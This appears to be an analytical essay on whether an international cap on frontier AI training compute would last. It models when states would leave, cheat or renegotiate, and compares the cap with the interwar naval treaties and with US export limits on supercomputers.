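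### How quickly the others must notice a breach

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, works out when two states can enforce a deal by threatening to end it. Suppose the deal is worth z a year to the first state and 1 − z to the second. A state that defects while the other complies receives a a year, until the other notices after Δ years. From then on neither cooperates, and each loses c a year. If states discount the future at rate r, the first one complies as long as

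rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)].

For the second state, 1 − z replaces z. With an even split, a discount rate of 10% and c = 1, the deal holds when defecting yields 2 a year, even if the other side needs almost seven years to notice. If defecting yields 10 a year, the other side has to notice within about 18 months, and at 50 a year, within four months. Fearon keeps these payoffs constant, but under a headroom cap a state gains nothing by defecting until the cap binds, and the gain then grows. Monitoring that was fast enough at first can therefore become too slow.

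Fearon also expects governments to look ahead. If they think nobody could enforce an agreement, they either don't bargain or sign something vague for political reasons, so the treaties they negotiate seriously are mostly ones they believe they can enforce. Governments have less reason to apply this test to a headroom cap, because the hard part of enforcement is years away and may fall to a different government. Leaders could agree on a precise number with no better plan for enforcing it than they would have for a vague agreement.

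### When would leaving pay?

A small model shows what the timing depends on. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Suppose the run a state wants grows fivefold a year, so t years after the cap begins to bind, it wants a run 5^t times the cap. If it values the extra compute by its logarithm, its gain from exceeding the cap is

b × t × ln 5,

where b is the value it puts on each unit of the logarithm. If leaving the agreement costs a fixed amount L, the state leaves at

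t = L / (b ln 5).

With b = 1 and L = 4, the government leaves after about 2.5 years, when the training run it wants is about 55 times the cap. If the run it wants only doubles in size each year, it leaves after 5.8 years.

The penalty for breaking the cap is largely reputational. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the parties cannot switch off one another's AI development. On that assumption, great powers face only minor material penalties, and reputation is their main reason to comply. Reputation matters more if countries with advanced AI continue to gain from trading with others, but Finke is uncertain whether they will.

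But L is unlikely to stay fixed, because a state that leaves also frees its rival to train larger models. The longer the cap has been binding, the further the rival would go beyond it, and the more its restraint is worth. If each unit of the logarithm of the rival's extra compute costs the state d, and the rival follows immediately, the cost of leaving becomes

L(t) = L0 + d × t × ln 5,

where L0 is the fixed part. The state now leaves at

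t = L0 / [(b − d) ln 5].

If d is at least as large as b, the loss from leaving always exceeds the gain. The table takes b = 1 and L0 = 4. Its last column replaces the logarithm with the square root of compute, then subtracts one so that the gain starts at zero. Using the square root is closer to valuing a model by the length of the tasks it can complete.

| Cost of the rival's extra compute (d) | State leaves after (logarithm) | State leaves after (square root) |
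|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.25 | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | 5.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.8 | 12.4 years | 3.8 years |
| 1 or more | never | never |

The cap's survival therefore depends mainly on whether a government minds its rival's larger models as much as it wants its own. For a government that cares only about its position relative to the rival, b equals d, because equal advances by both sides cancel out. If it also believes that very large runs are dangerous whoever makes them, b falls and d rises, and it has good reason to keep the cap. For a government that mostly wants cheaper medicine and faster growth, and expects some benefit from foreign models too, b is well above d, and it will eventually want to leave.

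These values can change. Downs and colleagues think new technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A serious accident with a large model could make a binding cap easier to keep, and convincing progress in making such models safe would make it harder to keep.

### Raising the cap together, or cheating

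Two governments that both dislike the cap can agree to raise it, which spares them the losses from leaving. If they multiply the cap by m and both use the extra room, each gains b × ln m from its own larger runs and loses d × ln m from the other's. Both prefer the raise if, for each of them, b exceeds d by enough to outweigh the trouble of negotiating.

This is almost the same condition that decides whether a state would ever leave. Two similar states with b above d would therefore raise the cap soon after it began to bind, years before leaving became worthwhile. With b below d, they would neither raise it nor leave, but each would still gain by secretly exceeding the cap while the other complied.

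Suppose the other side catches a cheat with probability p. An undetected breach brings the full gain, G = b × t × ln 5. A state that is caught must destroy the model and pay a penalty P. It does better to cheat than to comply if

(1 − p) × G > p × P, or p < G / (G + P).

With b = 1 and P = 4, a detection probability of 29% is enough to deter cheating one year after the cap binds. The required probability rises to 50% after 2.5 years and 67% after five. If the penalty grows as fast as the gain from cheating, for example because exposure would also end the rival's restraint, the required probability stays the same.

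A state that can also leave openly has less need to cheat in later years. Suppose a state doesn't mind its rival's larger runs (d = 0) and would lose 4 by either leaving or being caught. After five years, cheating is its best choice only if the chance of detection is below 33%. Otherwise, it does better to leave. Its temptation to cheat is strongest at around 2.5 years, when leaving first becomes worthwhile.

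All of this assumes that the cheat loses the model if caught. If it can keep the model, it cheats whenever G exceeds p × P, and after 2.5 years even certain detection no longer deters it. Inspectors would need to catch the run before it finished. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could make unapproved runs extremely hard to hide, while Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, treat detecting hidden computing capacity as the deciding problem.

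### The leader meets the ceiling first

The same cap would affect the country that leads in AI compute very differently from the one that follows. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts total American computing power at about ten times China's. If the largest training runs in each country differed by the same ratio and both grew fivefold a year, Chinese runs would reach the cap about 17 months after American ones. During those months, the cap would hold back the United States while China caught up.

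The actual gap may be smaller. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as highly inventive despite having far less computing power. That inventiveness matters more under a cap, because once both countries reach the same limit on training compute, the one with better methods has the better models. The United States could then lose its lead.

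In the model, a head start makes leaving more attractive. For the first 17 months, the leader can leave without freeing its rival to exceed the cap, because the rival isn't yet able to. With d = 0.5, the leader leaves after 3.5 years rather than 5.0. Even with b and d both equal to 1, values at which two equal states would never leave, the leader's net gain rises to ln 10, about 2.3, and stays there. An L0 of 4 is enough to keep it in the agreement, but with an L0 of 2 it leaves after 15 months.

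Politicians who see AI as a race for supremacy would assign very high values to b and d. An essay in Lawfare describes American and Chinese competitors who believe that the winner will rule the world, and warns that the loser could face annihilation in a war. If b and d are both ten times larger, the leader's head start is worth 23 instead of 2.3. An L0 of 4 is then far too small to outweigh it, and a damaged reputation looks minor by comparison.

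Fearon reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, that unequal deals are harder to enforce because the state that does worse under them has more reason to defect, especially if it is powerful enough to do well without a deal. The follower can also be dissatisfied, as Japan was under naval treaties that allowed it a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. An equal compute cap avoids that grievance, but it restricts the leader first, and the leader is the state best placed to do without the agreement.

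The leader would probably ask for a higher cap before it left. The follower would prefer to refuse, since it gains nothing from a raise it can't yet use, but once the leader can credibly threaten to leave, a modest raise is better for the follower than no cap. In the simplest version of the model, with b = 1 and a fixed L of 4, the leader stays as long as the run it wants is no more than 55 times the cap. The follower could therefore keep the leader in the agreement by repeatedly accepting raises just large enough to preserve that ratio. The cap would then rise fivefold a year, always about 2.5 years behind the runs the leader wanted. It would still delay larger runs, but it would no longer be fixed.

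The two sides might argue over each increase in the cap for a long time. Fearon finds that states bargain harder when they expect a deal to last, because better terms are then worth more. In one of his examples, where states discount the future by 10% a year, the slowest type of bargaining he considers produces agreement within a year about 63% of the time. If the old cap stays in force during the talks, delay hurts the leader more than the follower, which strengthens the follower's bargaining position until the leader is ready to leave the agreement.

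A state also has less reason to stay in the agreement when some of its rivals are outside it. Staying preserves the other members' restraint, but outsiders were never restraining themselves, so only the members' share of d counts against leaving. For example, a state with b = 1, L0 = 4 and a total d of 1 never leaves if all its rivals are members. If half of that d comes from a country outside the agreement, the effective d is 0.5 and the state leaves after five years.

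An outsider's progress would also make leaving easier to excuse. Under narrow conditions, international law allows a state to withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks one likely example is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. If this cut L0 from 4 to 2, the same state would leave after 2.5 years.

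Finke imagines an outsider that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build the data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends letting members leave on four months' notice, which would give them time to stay ahead. Members could then be free of the cap before the outsider had trained anything.

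## Why did Japan renounce the naval treaties in 1934?

From 1922 to 1936, treaties limited the size of the world's largest navies. Japan ended those limits openly and legally by giving the two years' notice that the main treaty required. Its reasons are relevant to a compute cap because Japan had been bound by the limits for more than a decade before it decided to leave.

### The limits of 1922 and 1930

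After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were all building or planning more capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the time). On 6 February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy. The treaty, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from Foreign Relations of the United States, allowed the United States and the British Empire a total of 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3. The treaty also limited each ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and these limits were the same for every country.

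The treaty's limits were binding from the start, so this was not a cap with headroom. Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history, according to a U.S. Naval Institute account of the treaties. Under the treaty, both countries abandoned their building programmes and scrapped ships, and Japan kept ten capital ships totalling 301,320 tons. But the Americans may have given up less than these plans suggest. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, thinks Congress would probably never have paid for the whole programme, and that without a treaty Japan would have built well beyond three-fifths of American strength.

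Japan's naval planners doubted that 60% of the American total was enough to win a battle in the Pacific. Their government accepted that limit in exchange for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. An American fleet sent against Japan would have to fight without well-equipped bases nearby.

The treaty limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster ship than a battleship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit the number of cruisers. Navies that could no longer build battleships built cruisers instead, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on totals for them. A second treaty, signed in London on 22 April 1930, set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936. The limits below are in tons and come from the text in NavWeaps' *International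 Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

| Type of ship | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns over 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
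| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

### The fight in Tokyo

Since 1922, a faction of Japanese admirals led by Kato Kanji had wanted a fleet at least 70% as strong as America's. In November 1929 the cabinet made 70% its demand, both overall and in heavy cruisers, and asked to keep Japan's existing 78,000 tons of submarines, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Japan got almost exactly 70% overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides considered essential in battle. It also had to cut its submarine fleet by about a third.

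The United States softened the heavy cruiser terms for Japan by agreeing to delay its last three ships. It planned to have fifteen by 1935 and would complete the other three no earlier than 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Japan's heavy cruiser strength would therefore be about 72% of America's in 1935, then fall to 68%, 64% and finally 60% if the Americans built on schedule. The Japanese navy could tolerate this for a few years, but it was clear in Tokyo that the ratio would get worse.

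Kato, by then chief of the naval staff, insisted that Japan's honour and safety required 70%. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, replied that refusing to compromise could start an arms race that Japan would lose. Hamaguchi won the emperor's support for a treaty and signed it despite the naval staff's objections. The navy and its allies then accused the government of usurping the emperor's right to command the armed forces. With support from senior statesmen and the public, the cabinet still got the treaty ratified on 2 October 1930.

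Six weeks later an assassin shot Hamaguchi, who died after months of illness. Kato had lost the argument over the treaty, but he kept campaigning inside the navy and eventually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. Andrade considers the treaty a major factor in the victory of Japan's militarists over its civilian politicians.

### Who was at the limit?

American admirals also disliked the treaties, but their government left much of its allowance unused. In May 1930, Congressman Fred Britten introduced a bill for all the ships needed to bring the fleet to treaty strength by 1936. The table below compares the bill's tonnages, as given by Andrade, with the treaty limits. The limit for aircraft carriers is from the 1922 treaty.

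| Type of ship | American limit (tons) | Tonnage still to be laid down in 1930 | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 73,500 | 51% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 55,500 | 37% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 42,100 | 80% |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 69,000 | 51% |
| Total | 481,200 | 240,100 | 50% |

Most of the destroyers and submarines in these figures were to replace ships that would be too old by 1936, so the fleet of 1930 was larger than the figures suggest, but it was short of light cruisers and carriers. Congress did not act on the bill, and President Hoover, who saw the treaty as a step towards disarmament, allowed little more than token replacement of old ships. On 12 September 1931, six days before the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee told reporters that no wars were in sight.

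Japan had no comparable room to grow. Its capital ships were already at 96% of their limit in 1922, and it had to get rid of submarines. It also negotiated permission to start replacing some destroyers and submarines early, which a navy with plenty of unused allowance would probably not have needed. Andrade concludes that the 1930 treaty allowed the United States, but not Britain or Japan, to expand its fleet considerably.

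The limits therefore constrained Japan while leaving the United States mostly free to build more. This suited Japan as long as the Americans didn't build, but if they did, Japan's position could get much worse without anyone changing or breaking the treaty. In 1930, for example, the United States had about 70,000 tons of light cruisers, so a Japanese fleet at its limit of 100,450 tons would have been more than 40% larger. If the Americans had used their full allowance, the same Japanese fleet would have been 30% smaller than theirs.

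Soon after taking office in 1933, Franklin Roosevelt ordered nearly a quarter of a billion dollars' worth of warships. In 1934 he persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft over eight years. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934), Grew, the American ambassador, explained to Washington why this mattered in Tokyo. He believed that Japan had based its naval policy on the assumption that the United States would never build up to treaty strength.

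### The notice and the walkout

Japan put its new demand to the Americans at preliminary talks in London on 24 October 1934, according to The World War II Multimedia Database. It had dropped its demand for 70% and now wanted to replace the ratios with a "common upper limit", a single total tonnage that no navy could exceed.

The 1922 treaty would end on 31 December 1936 if any party gave notice at least two years earlier. Otherwise, it would continue until two years after a party gave notice. Notice from one party would end the treaty for all of them and require them to hold a conference within a year.

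In December 1934 the emperor's advisers on the Privy Council approved the renunciation. The Poverty Bay Herald's *To Be Renounced* (1934) reports "great rejoicings" among senior naval officers, who radioed the news to squadrons and bases. To avoid acting alone, Japan asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would, so Ambassador Saito delivered notice for Japan only (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, confirms that it arrived on 29 December, two days before the deadline, and that the treaty would stay in force until the end of 1936.

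Japan gave notice to end only the 1922 treaty. It did not have to renounce the 1930 treaty, which was due to expire on the same day. The 1930 treaty required the parties to meet in 1935 to negotiate a replacement, and they opened a conference in London on 9 December. Japan had given notice almost a year before the conference began, although some later accounts suggest that it threatened to leave the treaties if the conference rejected its demand.

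The Japanese delegate, Admiral Nagano, presented the common upper limit again on 15 January 1936. The other delegations all explained their objections, and Japan withdrew from the conference that day. The old limits remained legally in force for another eleven and a half months.

### Why did Japan leave?

Japan's foreign ministry justified the decision partly on grounds of status. It called the inferior ratio "detrimental to our national prestige" and a source of lasting discontent among the Japanese people, according to the newspaper report *Full Security* (Papers Past). The ministry also argued that advances in warships and aircraft had made the old limits inadequate for Japan's defence. The concern about status was probably genuine, since by the 1930s, according to the Naval Institute's account, years of bargaining had turned fleets into measures of national standing as well as safety.

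But the ratio had been unequal since 1922, so it can't by itself explain why Japan left in 1934. For most of that time, even the treaty's fiercest critics asked for 70%, which was still an inferior ratio. Japan cared about military strength as well as equal treatment, and it soon refused a limit that was equal. In January 1937 Britain asked it to accept a 14-inch limit on battleship guns that would have applied to every navy. Japan replied that it opposed limiting the quality of ships without also limiting their quantity (Hull, 1937, *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*).

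The navy's growing power at home explains the timing better. In 1930 a prime minister could still overrule the naval staff, though with serious consequences. By 1934 Kato's faction controlled the navy, and civilian leaders feared assassination and military coups. Grew reported that young officers had been plotting the month before to kill senior members of the government, and described liberal opinion as "inarticulate and largely impotent". American admirals had also testified against the 1930 treaty, but because politicians were in charge in Washington, the Senate approved it by 58 votes to 9.

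Japan's seizure of Manchuria better explains why nobody offered it a compromise than why it renounced the treaties. The treaties of 1922 were a package that included a promise by nine countries to respect China's independence and keep its trade open to all. Henry Stimson, then the American secretary of state, wrote in February 1932 that violating any of them would endanger the rest. Because Japan had taken Manchuria and left the League of Nations, other countries put little trust in its assurances about a larger navy. The Spectator's *The Denounced Treaty* (1935) conceded that Japanese supremacy in the western Pacific might be acceptable in other circumstances, but not given Japan's record in China.

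Roosevelt's big naval building programme can't be the original cause of Japan's renunciation, because Kato's faction had been fighting the ratios since long before Roosevelt took office. But the programme probably gave the faction a better argument, because officers could now say that the inferior ratio was about to become real. Japan gave notice within a year of the programme. In January 1936 a Japanese spokesman said that the United States' building up to its treaty limits "causes uneasiness in Japan", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Policy* (1936), which fits Grew's account of what Japan had been assuming.

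Grew expected the programme to have the opposite effect. Nearly half of Japan's budget already went to the army and navy, and its national debt was approaching a full year's national income. Grew thought Japan would "under no circumstances" invite an arms race and would look for a compromise once the Americans had built up to their limits. No compromise came before the treaties expired. Grew was judging what a prudent finance minister would do, although he also reported that the military could overrule such ministers.

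Grew may have been wrong about the economics too. In the 1920s, governments believed that cutting arms spending would make them richer, so naval treaties were popular with finance ministers. By the mid-1930s, deficit spending, including spending on warships, had quickly revived Japan's economy. The treaty limits, once a way to save money, now restricted spending that appeared to work.

The best explanation seems to be that the people who had always opposed the treaty gained control of the decision. American naval building and national pride helped them make their case, and Japan's actions in Manchuria had already lost it the goodwill it would have needed to get better terms. Japan kept the limits for over thirteen years after they took effect in August 1923, even though they constrained it throughout. A limit that binds a great power can therefore last quite a long time, provided that the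 government that accepted it remains in control and still sees some benefit in it.

### How a common upper limit compares with a compute cap

Japan proposed a common upper limit on navies, and the countries with larger navies refused it. A compute cap would also set the same limit for every country. *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* describes the Japanese plan, in which navies above the common level would scrap ships to reach it and smaller ones could build up to it, with small adjustments for especially vulnerable countries. Japan hoped to set the level low enough that it would have to make substantial cuts itself. Saito told reporters that Japan would discard half its navy if the others accepted the idea.

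Davis, who led the American delegation, replied that equal fleets would not make countries equally secure. Japan could concentrate its navy close to home, while Britain and the United States had to defend distant possessions across several oceans, so an equal Japanese fleet would be superior in its own waters. He argued that the existing ratios already gave each country the advantage near its own coast. Davis later told the Senate, in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), that the plan would turn 5-5-3 into either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. The United States offered instead to cut all fleets in proportion, which would have kept the ratio.

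A headroom cap on compute most resembles the 5-5-5 version, because nobody has to scrap anything and the country that is behind may catch up. Davis's reasoning suggests that an American government might object to giving up a lead in exchange for equality on paper. The geographical part of the argument is much weaker for AI, because people can use a trained model almost anywhere, whereas a battleship in the wrong ocean is of little use. American officials would need a different argument, such as differences in the quality of training methods or in what each government would do with the models.

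The comparison also fails because the common upper limit applied to the total size of a fleet, whereas a compute cap applies to a single training run. The cap's closest naval equivalent is the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship, which was the same for every country from the beginning. As long as the treaties also limited totals, neither country's main objection was to the battleship limit.

A limit on individual ships looked worse to Japan once there were no limits on fleet totals. A country with fewer ships has a good reason to make each one more powerful, and a rule that prevents this while letting its rival build any number of ships preserves the rival's advantage. China could see a cap on training runs in the same way. If the United States has ten times as much computing power, as Astral Codex Ten estimates, it could do ten runs at the cap for every Chinese one, or use the extra computing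 power for experiments. A Chinese government might prefer to concentrate its chips on one very large run, which the cap forbids. The same cap for both countries might therefore not satisfy a government that wants equality.

Under a compute cap, the United States, rather than China, would be in Japan's position. Japan had reached its limit under the naval treaties while the United States, which had more industry, still had unused allowance. The leader in AI would reach a compute cap first, so the United States would lose relative strength as China lawfully grew.

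A common naval limit also raised the question of who counted as a party. At the London conference, the delegate of the Irish Free State asked how such a limit would apply to members of the British Commonwealth. According to Papers Past, he said that if every power could build up to the limit, then in theory his country could too. If each Dominion could claim the limit separately, the Commonwealth would have been allowed several fleets. A compute cap on single training runs partly avoids this problem because the number of parties doesn't change the size of the largest lawful run. However, allies could still each train a model at the cap and share the results.

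Japan's domestic politics are a less neat parallel for AI. AI developers resemble the admirals in that a limit restrains them and the government needs their technical advice. But they don't command armed forces, and they don't all want the same thing, as the split among company leaders over a slowdown in September 2026 showed. More generally, a government can accept a limit against the wishes of powerful opponents and lose to them later. Hamaguchi won every formal vote on the 1930 treaty, but his opponents got their way within four years.

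A notice period would also work differently for a compute cap. Large warships took years to build, so two years' notice gave other navies a chance to respond before the limits ended. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run developers want would grow 25-fold in two years. A government that felt threatened would be unlikely to wait that long, and a shorter notice period would leave less time to negotiate a replacement. Even with two years, the naval powers couldn't agree on a replacement that kept the limits on total tonnage.

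The British and American governments also made only a limited effort to save the treaty system. In 1930 the British prime minister led his country's delegation, and Hoover sent two cabinet members. For the last conference, Roosevelt sent a diplomat and the head of the navy, and the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, did not take part. Both governments had alternatives ready and expected to win an arms race. France took the end of the treaty even more calmly, and Papers Past quotes its official reaction as "so much the better".

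Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) concludes more broadly that the breakdown showed how vulnerable a limit is when it doesn't cover every relevant country and technology. The gap in the 1922 rules on cruisers is an example. A compute cap that ignored experiments, synthetic data or the running of finished models would have similar gaps.

### The 1936 treaty and its escalator clause

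The 1930 treaty contained an escalator clause. If new construction by any other power threatened one of the three navies, that navy could exceed its tonnage limit, and the other two could then increase their tonnage proportionately. A diplomatic letter shows that Britain invoked this clause to keep five old light cruisers, although Andrade writes that nobody ever used it. In the letter, Saito informed Washington that Japan would respond by keeping one of its own, the 3,120-ton *Tsushima*.

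After Japan's walkout, the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, did not limit the total size of fleets. It kept the 35,000-ton maximum for battleships, lowered the maximum gun size from 16 to 14 inches, and required each country to announce its building plans in advance. Davis told the Senate that Japan had denounced the 1922 treaty for being too rigid, and that a more flexible one might last longer.

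The 14-inch gun limit lasted about a year. Under the treaty, it would return to 16 inches if any of the five countries that had signed in 1922 failed to accept 14 inches by 1 April 1937. Every other major naval power had agreed to the lower figure by January, but Japan refused on 27 March, as the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard, 1937). The limit then rose automatically. This provision was separate from the escalator clause, and in practice it let a country outside the treaty set the members' limit.

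The escalator clause raised the limit on battleship size. If an outside country built or authorised a ship over the limits, any member could announce that it intended to exceed them too. The members then had three months to agree on the smallest possible increase, after which each could exceed the limits on its own. In February 1938, after persistent reports that Japan was building oversized ships, the three governments asked it for its plans. According to a chronology on ibiblio, they wrote that they would have to treat the reports as authentic unless Japan explicitly denied them. Japan declined to disclose anything. The members then began to raise their limit because of the reports and Japan's refusal to answer, without proof that anybody had exceeded it.

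On 30 June 1938, the treaty's members raised the limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure on which the parties could agree (Hansard 1938). Britain promised not to build above 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped that other European navies would do the same. When members can leave the old limit unless they agree on a new one, the country that wants the largest ships has the most influence over the number. An escalator clause in a compute agreement could likewise give the most influence over the new cap to whichever member wanted the largest training run.

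## What happened to other ceilings once they were reached?

Japan left the older naval treaties, and the countries that signed the last one used an escalator clause to raise its limit. Governments have faced similar choices over very different ceilings. The United States set limits in domestic law on exports of powerful computers and on its own borrowing. Russia accepted treaty limits on military equipment near the edges of Europe, and Canada accepted treaty limits on greenhouse gases.

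### American limits on computer exports

In the 1990s American companies needed a government licence to sell powerful computers to many countries, because the government wanted to keep such machines out of foreign weapons programmes. It rated each computer in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, by combining the speeds of its processors, adjusted for the length of the numbers they handled. MTOPS measures speed, as FLOP/s does, whereas a cap on training compute limits a total. This is still the closest precedent for a compute cap, because governments set a fixed threshold for computing power while the technology was improving exponentially.

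The limit was 195 MTOPS in 1992, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a history written for Congress. The Clinton administration soon wanted to raise it to 2,000. Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, coordinated its controls with Washington and would accept only 1,500. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), the official notice of the change, reports that the two countries settled on 1,500 in February 1994 while the United States kept pressing for 2,000.

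In January 1996 the administration went ahead with a looser system that sorted countries into four tiers (described in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, a 2000 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency). Tier 1, mostly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences, and Tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000.

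From then on, the president could raise the licensing limit through a new Commerce Department regulation. The table shows the limits for Tier 3, except that the 1992 and 1994 figures are the general thresholds for a supercomputer. Exports of weaker machines to China also needed licences.

| Date | Civilian limit (MTOPS) | Military limit (MTOPS) | Civilian limit compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
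| 1992 | 195 | 195 | – |
| 24 February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| 25 January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 4.7 times |
| 3 August 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 | 1.8 times |
| 10 March 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 | 1.6 times |
| 13 October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| 19 January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| 3 March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

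Between August 1999 and March 2002, the civilian limit rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. It grew by a factor of 27 in 31 months, or about 3.6 per year. Some of this was catching up, since the limit had not changed for three and a half years before that. Measured from January 1996, it grew by a factor of about 1.7 per year.

Officials justified the increases mainly by saying that they could no longer control the weaker machines. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) calls computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less "uncontrollable" because they were so widely available. The bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) dropped the separate limit for military buyers. That limit was based on the belief that computers with eight processors were harder to obtain or assemble than those with four, which officials no longer held.

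McLoughlin and Fergusson put a typical new desktop computer of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limit many Chinese families would have needed an American export licence to buy a home computer. But older, slower machines were still useful for designing weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an anecdote that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a 958 MTOPS supercomputer.

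The schedule also favoured increases. In July 1999 the administration promised to review the limits every six months. The August 1999 notice announced that the next review would probably raise the Tier 2 limit from 20,000 to between 32,000 and 36,000 MTOPS. The limit rose to 33,000 in March 2000 (Federal Register, 2000). Officials could in principle have used the review to keep or lower the limit, but they had announced a likely increase before it began.

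#### The waiting period

Russia had reportedly evaded the licensing rules to get 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Sun Microsystems machine had turned up at a Chinese military research institute. In November 1997 Congress tried to slow the president down by passing a law that required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. According to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Implements National Defense Authorization Act Provisions on High Performance Computers*, the requirement covered machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, which civilian buyers had previously been able to get without the government being notified.

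The president could raise the notification level, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change. The report had to discuss whether other countries sold similar computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

| New notification level (MTOPS) | Report to Congress | Took effect | President announced the next increase |
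|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 26 July 1999 | 23 January 2000 | 1 February 2000 |
| 12,500 | 16 February 2000 | 14 August 2000 | 3 August 2000 |
| 28,000 | 30 August 2000 | 26 February 2001 | 10 January 2001 |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | 20 March 2001 | 2 January 2002 |
| 190,000 | 2 January 2002 | 3 March 2002 | – |

The wait delayed the increases but didn't prevent any of them. The 28,000 level lasted 22 days, and two of the new levels were out of date before they took effect because the president had already announced the next one.

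Until 2002, the required delay applied only to the notification level, and the president raised the civilian licensing limit immediately each time. In the first two rounds, the administration also chose to delay the military limit until the notification level rose. By January 2001 it had stopped doing so, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised the limit immediately for all Tier 3 buyers. In 2002 the licensing limit and the notification level rose on the same day, after the full 60 days, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2002).

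If a compute cap had a similar waiting period and the largest desired runs grew fivefold a year, those runs would grow by a factor of about 2.2 during a 180-day wait and 1.3 during a 60-day wait. The waiting period would significantly delay an increase in the cap, but it wouldn't determine whether the cap is raised.

Congress could have stopped an increase only by passing another law. Nothing happened when the president's reports fell short, either. GAO found the president's two reports from 2000 inadequate because they covered only some of the military uses and never explained how those uses would affect American security. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the president had not fully met the law's requirements, but the new limit was already in place by then.

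The 1997 law kept export controls on powerful computers in place, although Congress did not hold the threshold at a particular number. In January 2001 President Clinton favoured abolishing the controls, but the law prevented him from doing so. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing it.

#### Clusters

The limit applied to individual computers, so buyers could stay under it by linking many smaller ones together. GAO reported in December 2000 that people had built such clusters from ordinary parts and reached speeds of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. An Indian research centre had such a cluster. Clusters worked, but they were harder to run than a single large machine because their owners had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would have done.

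GAO recommended that a panel of experts look for better ways to protect national security. Within about a month the president raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, partly because of clusters. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of a new Intel chip and let companies sell a popular server that used 32 of the chips. In 2003 the bureau, by then called the Bureau of Industry and Security, stopped requiring any licence or exception for most sales below 190,000 MTOPS (*High Performance Computer Update*, 2003). By 2004 the limits covered very little trade. That fiscal year, exporters applied for licences to sell China about $35 million worth of computer equipment, technology and software, while the United States sold China $780 million worth of computers and components. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

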